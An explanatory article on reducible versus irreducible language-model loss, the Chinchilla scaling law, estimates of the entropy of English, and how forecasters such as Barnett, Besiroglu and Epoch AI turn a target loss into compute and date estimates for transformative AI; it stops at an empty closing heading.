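# Reducible pretraining loss as a proxy for transformative AI capability

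## What is reducible loss?

Reducible loss is the part of a language model's prediction error that a better model could remove. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and even a perfect predictor would make some error on text that people wrote, because nobody writes in a fully predictable way. That remaining error is the irreducible loss, and any loss a real model has above it is reducible. The idea comes from information theory, and engineers use it to plan training runs. Some researchers also use it to estimate when AI will match people, by asking how small the reducible loss has to become first.

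### Next-token prediction

A model processes text as tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones and average about four to five characters in English. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over continuations such as "a" or "known". During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text. At each position, they adjust its parameters (the numbers that training sets) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

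A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model responds and acts. It uses worked examples or reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score as the reward.

A prediction's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. The average score over held-out text, which the model did not see in training, is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

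### Entropy and KL divergence

A bent coin is enough to show where the floor comes from. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a forecaster who knows this announces 90% before every flip. Heads then costs 0.152 bits and tails costs 3.322 bits, which averages out at 0.469 bits per flip. No other forecast does better over many flips:

| Forecast for heads | Average loss (bits) | Excess over the best forecast (bits) | Perplexity |
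|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.053 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.208 | 1.60 |

The 0.469 bits are the entropy of the coin, which doesn't depend on the forecast. Any loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the coin. Treating the coin as fair adds 0.531 bits per flip. Overconfidence also adds loss, as in the 99% forecast.

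The same split holds for any source p and any model q:

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

The loss −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), where p is the source's probability and q is the model's. Averaged over what the source produces, −log p gives the entropy and log(p/q) gives the KL divergence. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. Because the average runs over what the source produces, the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people do write, but it barely increases if the model gives a little probability to things people never write.

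For a language model, p is whatever process produces human text and q is the model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss on each token into the entropy of that token given the text before it, plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Training can change only the KL term, which is why *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the entropy "irreducible loss" and the KL term "reducible loss". *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise defines reducible error as the error that more data and a larger model can remove, and points out that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero.

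### From one token to a whole text

Loss is an average per token, but people care about whole texts. The chain rule connects them. The probability of a text is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log ratio between the source's probability for a text and the model's probability for it is the sum of the log ratios at each token. Averaging over texts from the source gives

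KL(whole text) = sum over all positions of the average KL(next token, given the tokens before it)

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives this derivation for language models. The averages are taken over human text, so the model always predicts from words a person wrote rather than from its own earlier output. The equality still concerns the texts the model would generate, because a model that writes by sampling one token at a time uses the same probabilities.

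A two-letter language illustrates the sum. The source writes H or T with equal probability, then repeats that letter 90% of the time. A model that gives each letter a probability of one half at both positions has the letter frequencies right, since H and T are also equally common in second place. Its extra loss is zero on the first letter and 0.531 bits on the second, the same as for treating the bent coin as fair, because it ignores what the first letter reveals about the second. Comparing whole texts gives the same answer. The source produces HH and TT 45% of the time each and HT and TH 5% each, the model gives each of the four a probability of 25%, and the KL divergence between these two distributions is again 0.531 bits.

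The example also shows that the floor depends on how much context the predictor has. The second letter has an entropy of 1 bit if the first is unknown and 0.469 bits if it is known. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in real text, the entropy of the next token cannot rise as the context grows, and they model its fall as a power law that approaches a limit. An irreducible loss is therefore always specific to a kind of text and a context length.

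### The Chinchilla scaling law

Nobody has the true probabilities of human text, so nobody can compute its entropy from the definition. Researchers estimate the floor from a scaling law instead, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and computing power. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

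L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with L in nats per token.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. As the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow without limit, the A and B terms shrink to zero and the loss approaches E.

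Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had used about the same amount of computation on a model four times as large and far less text. Putting both into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
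| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.30 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's loss is thus about 1.94 nats per token, of which about 0.25 is reducible. Its total loss is only 3% lower than Gopher's, but its reducible loss is nearly 20% lower. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, is 5.4 for the ideal predictor and 6.9 for Chinchilla.

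The 0.25-nat gap between the model and the true source is small for a single token, but by the chain rule it adds up across tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, perhaps two pages, it comes to about 247 nats, so a typical human text of that length is about 10^107 times as probable under the true source as under the model.

With Chinchilla's exponents, halving A/N^α takes about 8 times the parameters, and halving B/D^β takes about 12 times the data. Training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the reducible loss this way would take about 90 times the compute. Forecasts built on the law extend this arithmetic across many more orders of magnitude, where the formula is less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original runs well, but that its predictions for larger runs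 got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Reading E as the entropy of text also assumes, as Henighan and colleagues spell out, that a transformer could match the source exactly given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. If it could not, E would include some error that a different kind of model might remove. The fitted value of E is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the law to data reconstructed from a published figure and gets an E of 1.82. Under the refitted law, Chinchilla's total loss barely changes, to 1.97 nats, but the reducible part falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

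Recent models are close enough to their estimated floors that a small difference in loss can mean a large relative difference in reducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports losses in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models with different token vocabularies. Kimi-K2-Base, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a loss of 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682. The working floor, extrapolated from the losses of public models, was 0.593. DeepSeek's loss is only 7% higher than Moonshot's, but its reducible loss is twice as large, at 0.089 against 0.044. A slightly different floor would change that ratio considerably.

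### From a small loss to human-level ability

The forecasts are about transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This requires far more than a profitable new technology. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the definition, later warned that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of AI and a "4th industrial revolution".

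Entropy and KL divergence concern probabilities of text, so connecting them with ability requires a further premise. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) supply one in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They interpret KL divergence as the average evidence per token by which an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, can tell human text from the model's. The smaller the reducible loss, the more text the judge needs. They argue that if the loss falls so far that skilled observers cannot reliably tell even long, novel outputs from human text, the model performs at least as well as the people who wrote the human text. In their words, "indistinguishability implies competence". For example, a model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense, if it writes long new code bases that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether the code compiles.

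Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that although imitating people well enough implies matching their ability, matching their ability doesn't require imitating them. For example, a program can play Go extremely well in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. The difficulty of imitating people is therefore an upper bound on the difficulty of matching them, and AI could become transformative well before its text passes for human. They also don't require perfect imitation, which would take infinite compute under the scaling law. They claim that a base model has human-level ability at the work the text records if its reducible loss is below some threshold greater than zero.

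## How do forecasters turn a target loss into an estimate for transformative AI?

Forecasters first choose a loss that would mark human-level ability. They use a scaling law to estimate the training compute needed to reach that loss, then use projections of budgets, hardware and algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that compute. Choosing the loss is the unusual step, and forecasters have based it on the entropy of English, on test scores, and on how much text a judge needs to recognise that a machine wrote it.

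### The entropy of English

Barnett tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive in 2021, before the report with Besiroglu. The target was 0.6 bits per character, the low end of Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the entropy of printed English. Barnett took record results on eight text-prediction benchmarks from the website Papers With Code, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's records over time, and calculated when each line would reach 0.6. This needed no scaling law because the trend in records already includes the effects of any growth in compute or improvement in methods.

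The crossing dates ranged from November 2021, for a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103, to November 2034, for the character-by-character version of Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The median was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024. Barnett also ran the regression on the same data with a point every two weeks instead of one per new record, which gave a median at the end of December 2024, two and a half years later.

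Barnett presented the dates as what the trend would imply at face value, not as a personal forecast, and listed reasons to distrust them. Instead of estimating each benchmark's entropy, Barnett tried values from 0.4 to 0.8, near a figure then 70 years old, and found that the choice moved the dates by a few years at most. Papers With Code relied on users to submit results, so its records were incomplete. A straight line might also be the wrong curve, and many recent records came from models trained on extra data, which Barnett thought was arguably cheating.

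One of the dates can now be roughly checked. In 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users to predict the WikiText-103 record two years ahead. In February 2023 the record among models without extra training data was a perplexity of 14.8 per word. At 5.1 to 5.6 characters per word, that is about 0.7 to 0.76 bits per character, still above the target 15 months after the predicted crossing. The comparison isn't strict, because Barnett's records didn't exclude models with extra data.

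Barnett (2023), in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, later pointed out a more basic problem with setting the target loss equal to the entropy of text. Reaching that target requires a reducible loss of zero, and so infinite compute. The target therefore had to be slightly above the entropy, but the 2021 method gave no way to determine how far above.

### Test scores

One way to find that distance is to extrapolate test scores, as Lukas Finnveden did in 2020 with the results of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI had trained eight versions of different sizes and given them all the same tests, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable score, and plotted them against each version's loss. Finnveden then used an earlier OpenAI scaling law to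 convert loss into compute.

Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss rather than model size because all eight versions of GPT-3 had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more text than an efficient training run would use for the small versions. The extra text improved the small versions' scores, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up efficiently.

Most categories improved smoothly and at similar rates as the loss fell, but arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models improved little until the largest versions. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores. These fits suggested that near-perfect results would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. At 2020 prices, the larger range would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, which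 buys roughly 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP at Finnveden's estimate of the price of compute.

This approach assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. It also depends on the tests, none of which stretched the limits of human ability. Finnveden thought that even near-perfect scores would give little direct evidence that a model could plan over the long term or come up with new scientific ideas. A model with such scores could probably automate tasks like customer service and routine coding, but probably not most economic activity. The extrapolation therefore estimates the loss at which a model would reach human-level test scores, but not how much more progress transformative AI would require.

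### Text that passes for human

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach (2023) measures a model by how many tokens a judge has to read, on average, to tell its text from human text at a stated confidence. They call this number the model's k-performance, or k, and use it instead of tests. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, nearly every game ends too soon for the difference to show, so the program is probably at least about as good as a grandmaster.

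Suppose an ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both a human source and a model. The judge reads a text one token at a time, starting from even odds that a person or the model wrote it. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the human source and q is its probability under the model. The log odds therefore change by log(p/q) with each token, and on human text the average change equals the reducible loss.

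A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is ln 9, or 2.2 nats, from the starting log-odds. The judge will stop on the wrong side about one time in ten, so the average net movement toward the right answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the average movement per token gives the average number of tokens the judge needs. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such tests in the 1940s.

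Real judges aren't ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 might underweight every clue by that factor or might notice only 2% of the clues. On average the two come to the same thing. The formula is then

k ≈ slowdown factor × 1.76 / reducible loss

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would recognise its text after about 7 tokens. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 would need about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

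For research, the obvious length to require is that of a scientific paper. If the paper has 10,000 tokens and the slowdown factor is still 50, the reducible loss has to fall to 50 × 1.76 / 10,000, or about 0.009 nats. To find the compute, Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses the Chinchilla law with the best split of a budget of C FLOP between model size and data:

reducible loss ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

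Reaching a reducible loss of 0.009 nats then takes about 10^33 FLOP, roughly two billion times Chinchilla's training compute. The model would have about 500 trillion parameters and train on about 4 × 10^17 tokens, 800,000 times as much text as the largest dataset used to fit the Chinchilla law.

### How wide the estimate is

Because the exponent 0.154 is so small, a tenfold change in k or in the slowdown factor changes the required compute by a factor of about three million. Neither number is well known. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues for estimates and averaged the answers. The middle 70% of the resulting distribution for k runs from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, and for the slowdown factor it runs from about 10 to 290. Putting the ends and the implied medians into the formula gives these compute requirements, in FLOP:

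| Required k (tokens) | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 10^34 | 10^30 | 10^25 |
| 21,000 | 10^40 | 10^35 | 10^30 |
| 142,000 | 10^45 | 10^40 | 10^36 |

The requirement falls from left to right because a worse judge is easier to fool. If k and the slowdown factor are independent, the middle 70% of the combined distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP. Some of the distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, which would mean that transformative AI could already have arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore reduced the probability of those values and values slightly above them.

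They offered the method partly as an alternative to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated training compute from comparisons with the brain and with evolution. They criticised its estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is still very wide, but they argue that experiments could narrow it by several orders of magnitude.

Barnett gave a narrower personal estimate, with a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP using 2022 algorithms and 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. Barnett reasoned that someone who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not for a short blog post should put the slowdown factor between 10 and 50, and can then extrapolate to the length of a paper. With those slowdown factors, the formula gives almost exactly Barnett's central range for a paper of 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words), and 10^33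 to 10^38 FLOP for a paper of 10,000 tokens.

### An upper bound, and a date

Barnett and Besiroglu call the compute estimate "highly speculative" and describe it as a soft upper bound, since developers might find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers' text. Barnett warned that the bound could be far above the true requirement, which would make the approach "fairly useless", and thought the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting.

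Epoch AI, the research institute where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, turned the compute estimate into dates with an interactive model. The model bases k on the length of a typical paper, about 5,600 tokens, but allows values up to 222,000. Because the compute estimate is an upper bound, the model also moves it closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. Epoch AI gave no derivation for that fraction and said only that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this kind remained dominant.

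The model then compares the requirement with the compute developers could afford each year. Spending on the largest training run starts at about $60 million and grows toward a cap set as a share of world output. Chips get cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. The starting rate of algorithmic improvement is based on progress in computer vision. With default settings, the median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view.

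The forecast dates depend heavily on the inputs. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tried different settings in the interactive model, starting from a median of 2033. Raising the required k tenfold moved the median to 2057. Narrowing the slowdown factor to between 5 and 100 moved it to 2039, and a range of 2 to 5 moved it to 2076. Reducing the difficulty had less effect because the model already assumes that transformative AI hadn't arrived at 10^25 FLOP.

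Liu used nearly the same formula but reached a very different conclusion. Assuming a slowdown factor of 10, a 4,000-word paper and a training cost of $10 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, Liu estimated that a large enough model would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or architecture. Liu's estimate assumes 2023 prices and algorithms, while Epoch AI's model projects large improvements in both. The two conclusions are compatible if those improvements amount to a different kind of system.

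### Problems with the judge

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had commented on a draft, called the approach elegant and wondered why earlier forecasters hadn't thought of it. He recommended publication but wanted it to be clearer that the calculation forecasts an upper bound on compute, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold and on several simplifications. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from the scaling laws, which have many adjustable constants, but had no strong view on whether they overfit past data.

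Sempere was less happy with the slowdown factor. A judge who always updated too slowly could notice this and correct for it. Sempere suggested that people also update in the wrong direction, treating some evidence of a machine as evidence of a person. This matters for the forecast because extra text predictably makes up for slow updating but may not make up for clues the judge consistently misreads.

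The review also questions the assumption that a judge stops with almost exactly the required confidence. Suppose a model's text is nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but contains a rare, obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The judge would jump from uncertainty to near certainty in one step. Such mistakes barely raise the loss, which is an average over human text, but a judge reading the model's output would see them. Liu assumes that this difference becomes negligible once the model is close enough to the human source, but the scaling law describes only the loss on human text, so it can't be used to confirm this.

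To apply the argument to language, Barnett and Besiroglu also treat text as a stationary, ergodic process. Roughly, its statistics don't change over time, and one very long sample represents the whole. They say that real language doesn't quite meet these conditions but that the approximation may be useful. Sempere thought the approximation was reasonable but wondered whether it fails for texts that report new scientific discoveries.

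The slowdown factor can in principle be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Liu objects that nobody can calculate how an ideal judge would do on human text, because the text's true probabilities are unknown. He suggests asking people to distinguish between two language models instead.

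Liu also made a rough estimate from a large online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, which Liu converts to a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. That is well below the median of 53 from Epoch AI's poll and would raise the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude. The evidence is weak, however, because the game used several chatbots while Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4, and because the players could ask questions, whereas the judge in the formula only reads.

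### The assumptions behind the target

Even with a perfect estimate of the slowdown factor, the step from a target loss to transformative AI would depend on five assumptions:

1. Someone knows the irreducible loss E. The compute formula doesn't contain E directly, but checking whether a real model has reached 0.009 nats means subtracting E from its loss. The original Chinchilla fit and the later refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues differ by 0.13 nats, about 15 times the target.

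2. The scaling law holds at two billion times Chinchilla's compute. The refit would put the same target between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP instead of near 10^33. When Convergence Analysis put the refit into a version of Epoch AI's code with different default settings, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

3. Average loss tracks the relevant skill. The Chinchilla law describes internet text, and loss on scientific papers may fall at a different rate. Barnett called this use of loss "somewhat dubious" and thought that forecasters might need test results after all.

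4. The length of a text can stand for the length of a task. A 10,000-token paper may be the product of a year of experiments and failed ideas, most of which never appear in it.

5. Imitation implies competence. A model that writes papers indistinguishable from a researcher's must also be able to do the research that such papers report.

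## How low can the loss on human text go?

Checking whether a model has reached a reducible loss of 0.009 nats per token requires knowing the lowest possible loss, the entropy of the text, to within about half a percent. Researchers have tried to measure the entropy of English directly, by having people or programs predict text, and have estimated it by fitting the constant E in scaling laws. Both methods use the losses of actual predictors, which are never below the entropy, so the measurements give only an upper bound and can't rule out a better predictor that would lower it. Any estimate of the entropy itself therefore depends on an extrapolation or an extra assumption.

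### Guessing and betting

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, started from tables of letter frequencies. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space carries 4.76 bits per character if all the symbols are equally likely. Using the actual letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. The tables stopped there, so for longer contexts Shannon relied on an English speaker's knowledge of the language.

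In Shannon's experiment, the subject read the start of a passage and guessed the next letter until the guess was right, then moved on to the letter after it. The only subject was Shannon's wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). The passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

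Shannon used the guess counts to bound the entropy of the text. An identical twin who thought exactly like the guesser could reconstruct the passage from the counts alone, so the counts contain all the information in the text. The text's entropy therefore can't exceed the entropy of the counts.

The lower bound accounts for texts with different entropies producing the same guess counts. Suppose someone guesses each letter correctly on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try otherwise. Every letter could be an 80–20 choice between two candidates, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Alternatively, 60% of the letters could be certain and the other 40% coin flips, which gives only 0.4 bits. For 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

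The lower bound is less well supported than the upper bound. Shannon proved it only for an ideal predictor and relied on rough calculations to argue that it also held for a person. He also warned that over longer passages, the values become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guesses with bets, which show how likely a person thinks each letter is. Players divided their money among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct symbol paid 27 to 1. A player's loss can be calculated from how fast their fortune grows. At 1.3 bits per character, for example, the fortune grows about elevenfold with each character. Ren and colleagues report losses of 1.29 to 1.90 bits for 12 players betting on the Jefferson biography, and 1.26 and 1.30 bits for two players betting on a psychology book.

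Ren and colleagues ran Shannon's version online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They then drew small batches from the results to see how reliable the earlier studies could have been. With 100 sessions, about the size of Shannon's test, most estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. The estimates averaged about 0.07 bits lower than those from 1,000 sessions, because small samples miss rare letters that take many guesses. Using the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context, they arrived at 1.22 bits.

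### Extrapolating from programs

Programs can process far more text than volunteers can. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited*, compressed up to 7.8 gigabytes of text in six languages and extrapolated the results to unlimited text. Their new curve fitted better than earlier ones and suggested that the entropy was above zero but 20% lower than previously reported.

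Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, did the same with neural networks. They trained a 46-million-parameter network on English news, varying the amount of training text and the length of context. The lowest loss they measured was 1.21 bits per character. Extrapolating to unlimited training text gave 1.14, and extrapolating to unlimited context as well gave 1.12.

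Later models got well below that, though on different text. By 2019, Transformer-XL had reached 1.08 bits on cleaned Wikipedia articles. Meta's LLaMA-7B later reached about 0.71 on part of the same collection, although its training data included Wikipedia. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii fitted their curve to contexts of at most 50 characters for English, so their estimate of irreducible error may include some error that a longer context would remove.

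### Hilberg's conjecture

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss on the next token of real texts changed as they gave language models more of the preceding text. They went up to about 10,000 characters of context, 100 times as far as Shannon. They tested three public models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves and could test only on shorter contexts.

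On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss on English Wikipedia also kept falling. Poetry had a higher loss, which seemed to plateau. Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this difference came from the poems themselves or from how the genre related to the models' training data.

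About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models predicted with near certainty. The rest came from a gradual fall in uncertainty about the other tokens. One possible explanation is that words depend directly on words thousands of characters earlier. Another is that the whole text shares a hidden property, such as its subject, which becomes clearer as the text goes on.

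A loss that falls with more context doesn't prove that the entropy is falling, because the extra context might be correcting errors in how the model represents the text. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range patterns without using a model. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart still carried a little information about each other.

Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a curve proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. This curve falls towards zero as N grows. If it continued indefinitely, the total information in a text would grow only with the square root of its length, so each page would add less information than the one before.

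The new measurements are compatible with a limit of zero, but not with a decline as fast as Hilberg's curve. On that curve, going from 100 to 10,000 characters of context would cut the entropy tenfold, for example from 1.3 bits to 0.13. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the early part of the decline follows a power law whose exponent doesn't depend on the network's design, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. But they fitted the power law to short contexts, so we can't tell from it where the decline ends.

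Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report that most studies reject a limit of zero. Ren and colleagues couldn't rule out zero, partly because their measurements at the longest contexts fell below their fitted curve. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the apparent pattern could still come from the limited length of the texts. If the limit is zero, any fixed positive value of E will be too high for a sufficiently long context.

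### The entropy of a story's structure

These estimates don't explain why English has the entropy it does. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a value from how texts divide into parts. A story divides into a few episodes, each episode into a few events, and so on down to single tokens, forming a tree. Zhong and colleagues assumed that each part divides into at most K smaller parts and that every way of placing the divisions is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the entropy of the tree grows in proportion to the length of the text, at about 2.5 nats per token for K = 4.

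They tested this by having language models divide 925 stories from Reddit into meaningful parts. The sizes of those parts matched the random trees best at K = 4. The loss of Llama-3.3-70B on the same stories was 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. The best K was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured loss was higher for the kinds of text with a higher K.

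Zhong and colleagues chose K from the sizes of the parts rather than the loss, so they didn't just tune the model to get the right answer. But the tree records only where a text divides, not which words it contains, and it is unclear why the tree's entropy should equal the text's. The result also isn't evidence against Hilberg's conjecture. The tree's entropy grows in proportion to length because the model assumes that each part divides independently of the others.

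### The fitted constant E

The other route uses the constant E from a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, or 2.44 bits. Scheibner and colleagues found that OLMo 2 averages 4.79 characters per token on C4, which would make E about 0.51 bits per character. At 4 characters per token, it would be 0.61.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives a more recent estimate for web pages from August 2026, with a fitted floor of 0.46 bits per byte and a range of 0.38 to 0.48. A byte is one character in plain English text.

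| Source | Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One person guessing | Biography | 0.6–1.3 |
| Cover and King | 14 people betting | Biography, psychology book | 1.26–1.90 |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people guessing, extrapolated | Newspaper | 1.22 |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | Neural network, extrapolated | News | 1.12 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Loss of a large model | Reddit fiction | About 1 |
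| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fitted E | Internet text | 0.51–0.61 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Refitted E | Internet text | 0.55–0.66 |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* | Fitted E | Recent web pages | 0.46 |

The fitted floors are about half the estimates from human guessing. The two are compatible because the human figures are upper bounds, obtained from imperfect predictors with short contexts. The texts also differ, and the guessing and betting experiments left out capital letters and punctuation.

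A tokenizer that splits text into longer pieces gives more nats per token for the same text, so values of E from different tokenizers need converting before they can be compared. E also depends on the type of text and the length of context. The earlier floor of 0.593 bits per byte from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* was for educational web pages with only 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.46 for the recent web pages. Henighan and colleagues found a similar effect with images, where the floor for the same collection of photographs fell from 3.12 nats per token at 8 × 8 pixels to 2.64 at 16 × 16 and 2.20 at 32 × 32.

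The choice of formula can matter even more. Henighan and colleagues fitted the loss of OpenAI's language models with a power law that had no constant term, so the predicted loss approached zero. They said that even the largest models of 2020 didn't provide a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. For a set of mathematics problems, fitting loss against model size gave a floor of 0.28 nats and fitting it against compute gave 0.14, although a training setting may have affected the second fit.

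Extrapolation can even produce an impossible answer. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) fitted a curve to the entropy of model-written text using contexts of up to six characters, and the fitted limit was below zero for two of the samples.

Any estimate of reducible loss is uncertain because the floor is uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* reports a loss equivalent to 0.64 bits per byte for Delphi, an open model with 9.7 billion parameters. The reducible part of that loss is between 0.16 and 0.27 bits per byte, depending on where the floor lies in the fitted range.

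Some of that loss is certainly reducible whatever the value of E, because combining the predictions of three separately trained versions of Delphi lowered the loss by about 0.016 bits. That is less than a tenth of the estimated reducible loss, and the estimate of the rest depends on the extrapolation.

A model can be well calibrated and still have a large reducible loss, so checking its calibration doesn't reveal the floor either. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is well calibrated if it rains on half the days, even though the forecast ignores everything that distinguishes one day from another. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* found that correcting the confidence of 45 public models with a simple adjustment lowered their loss by less than 0.34%.

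### How a new E changes the forecast

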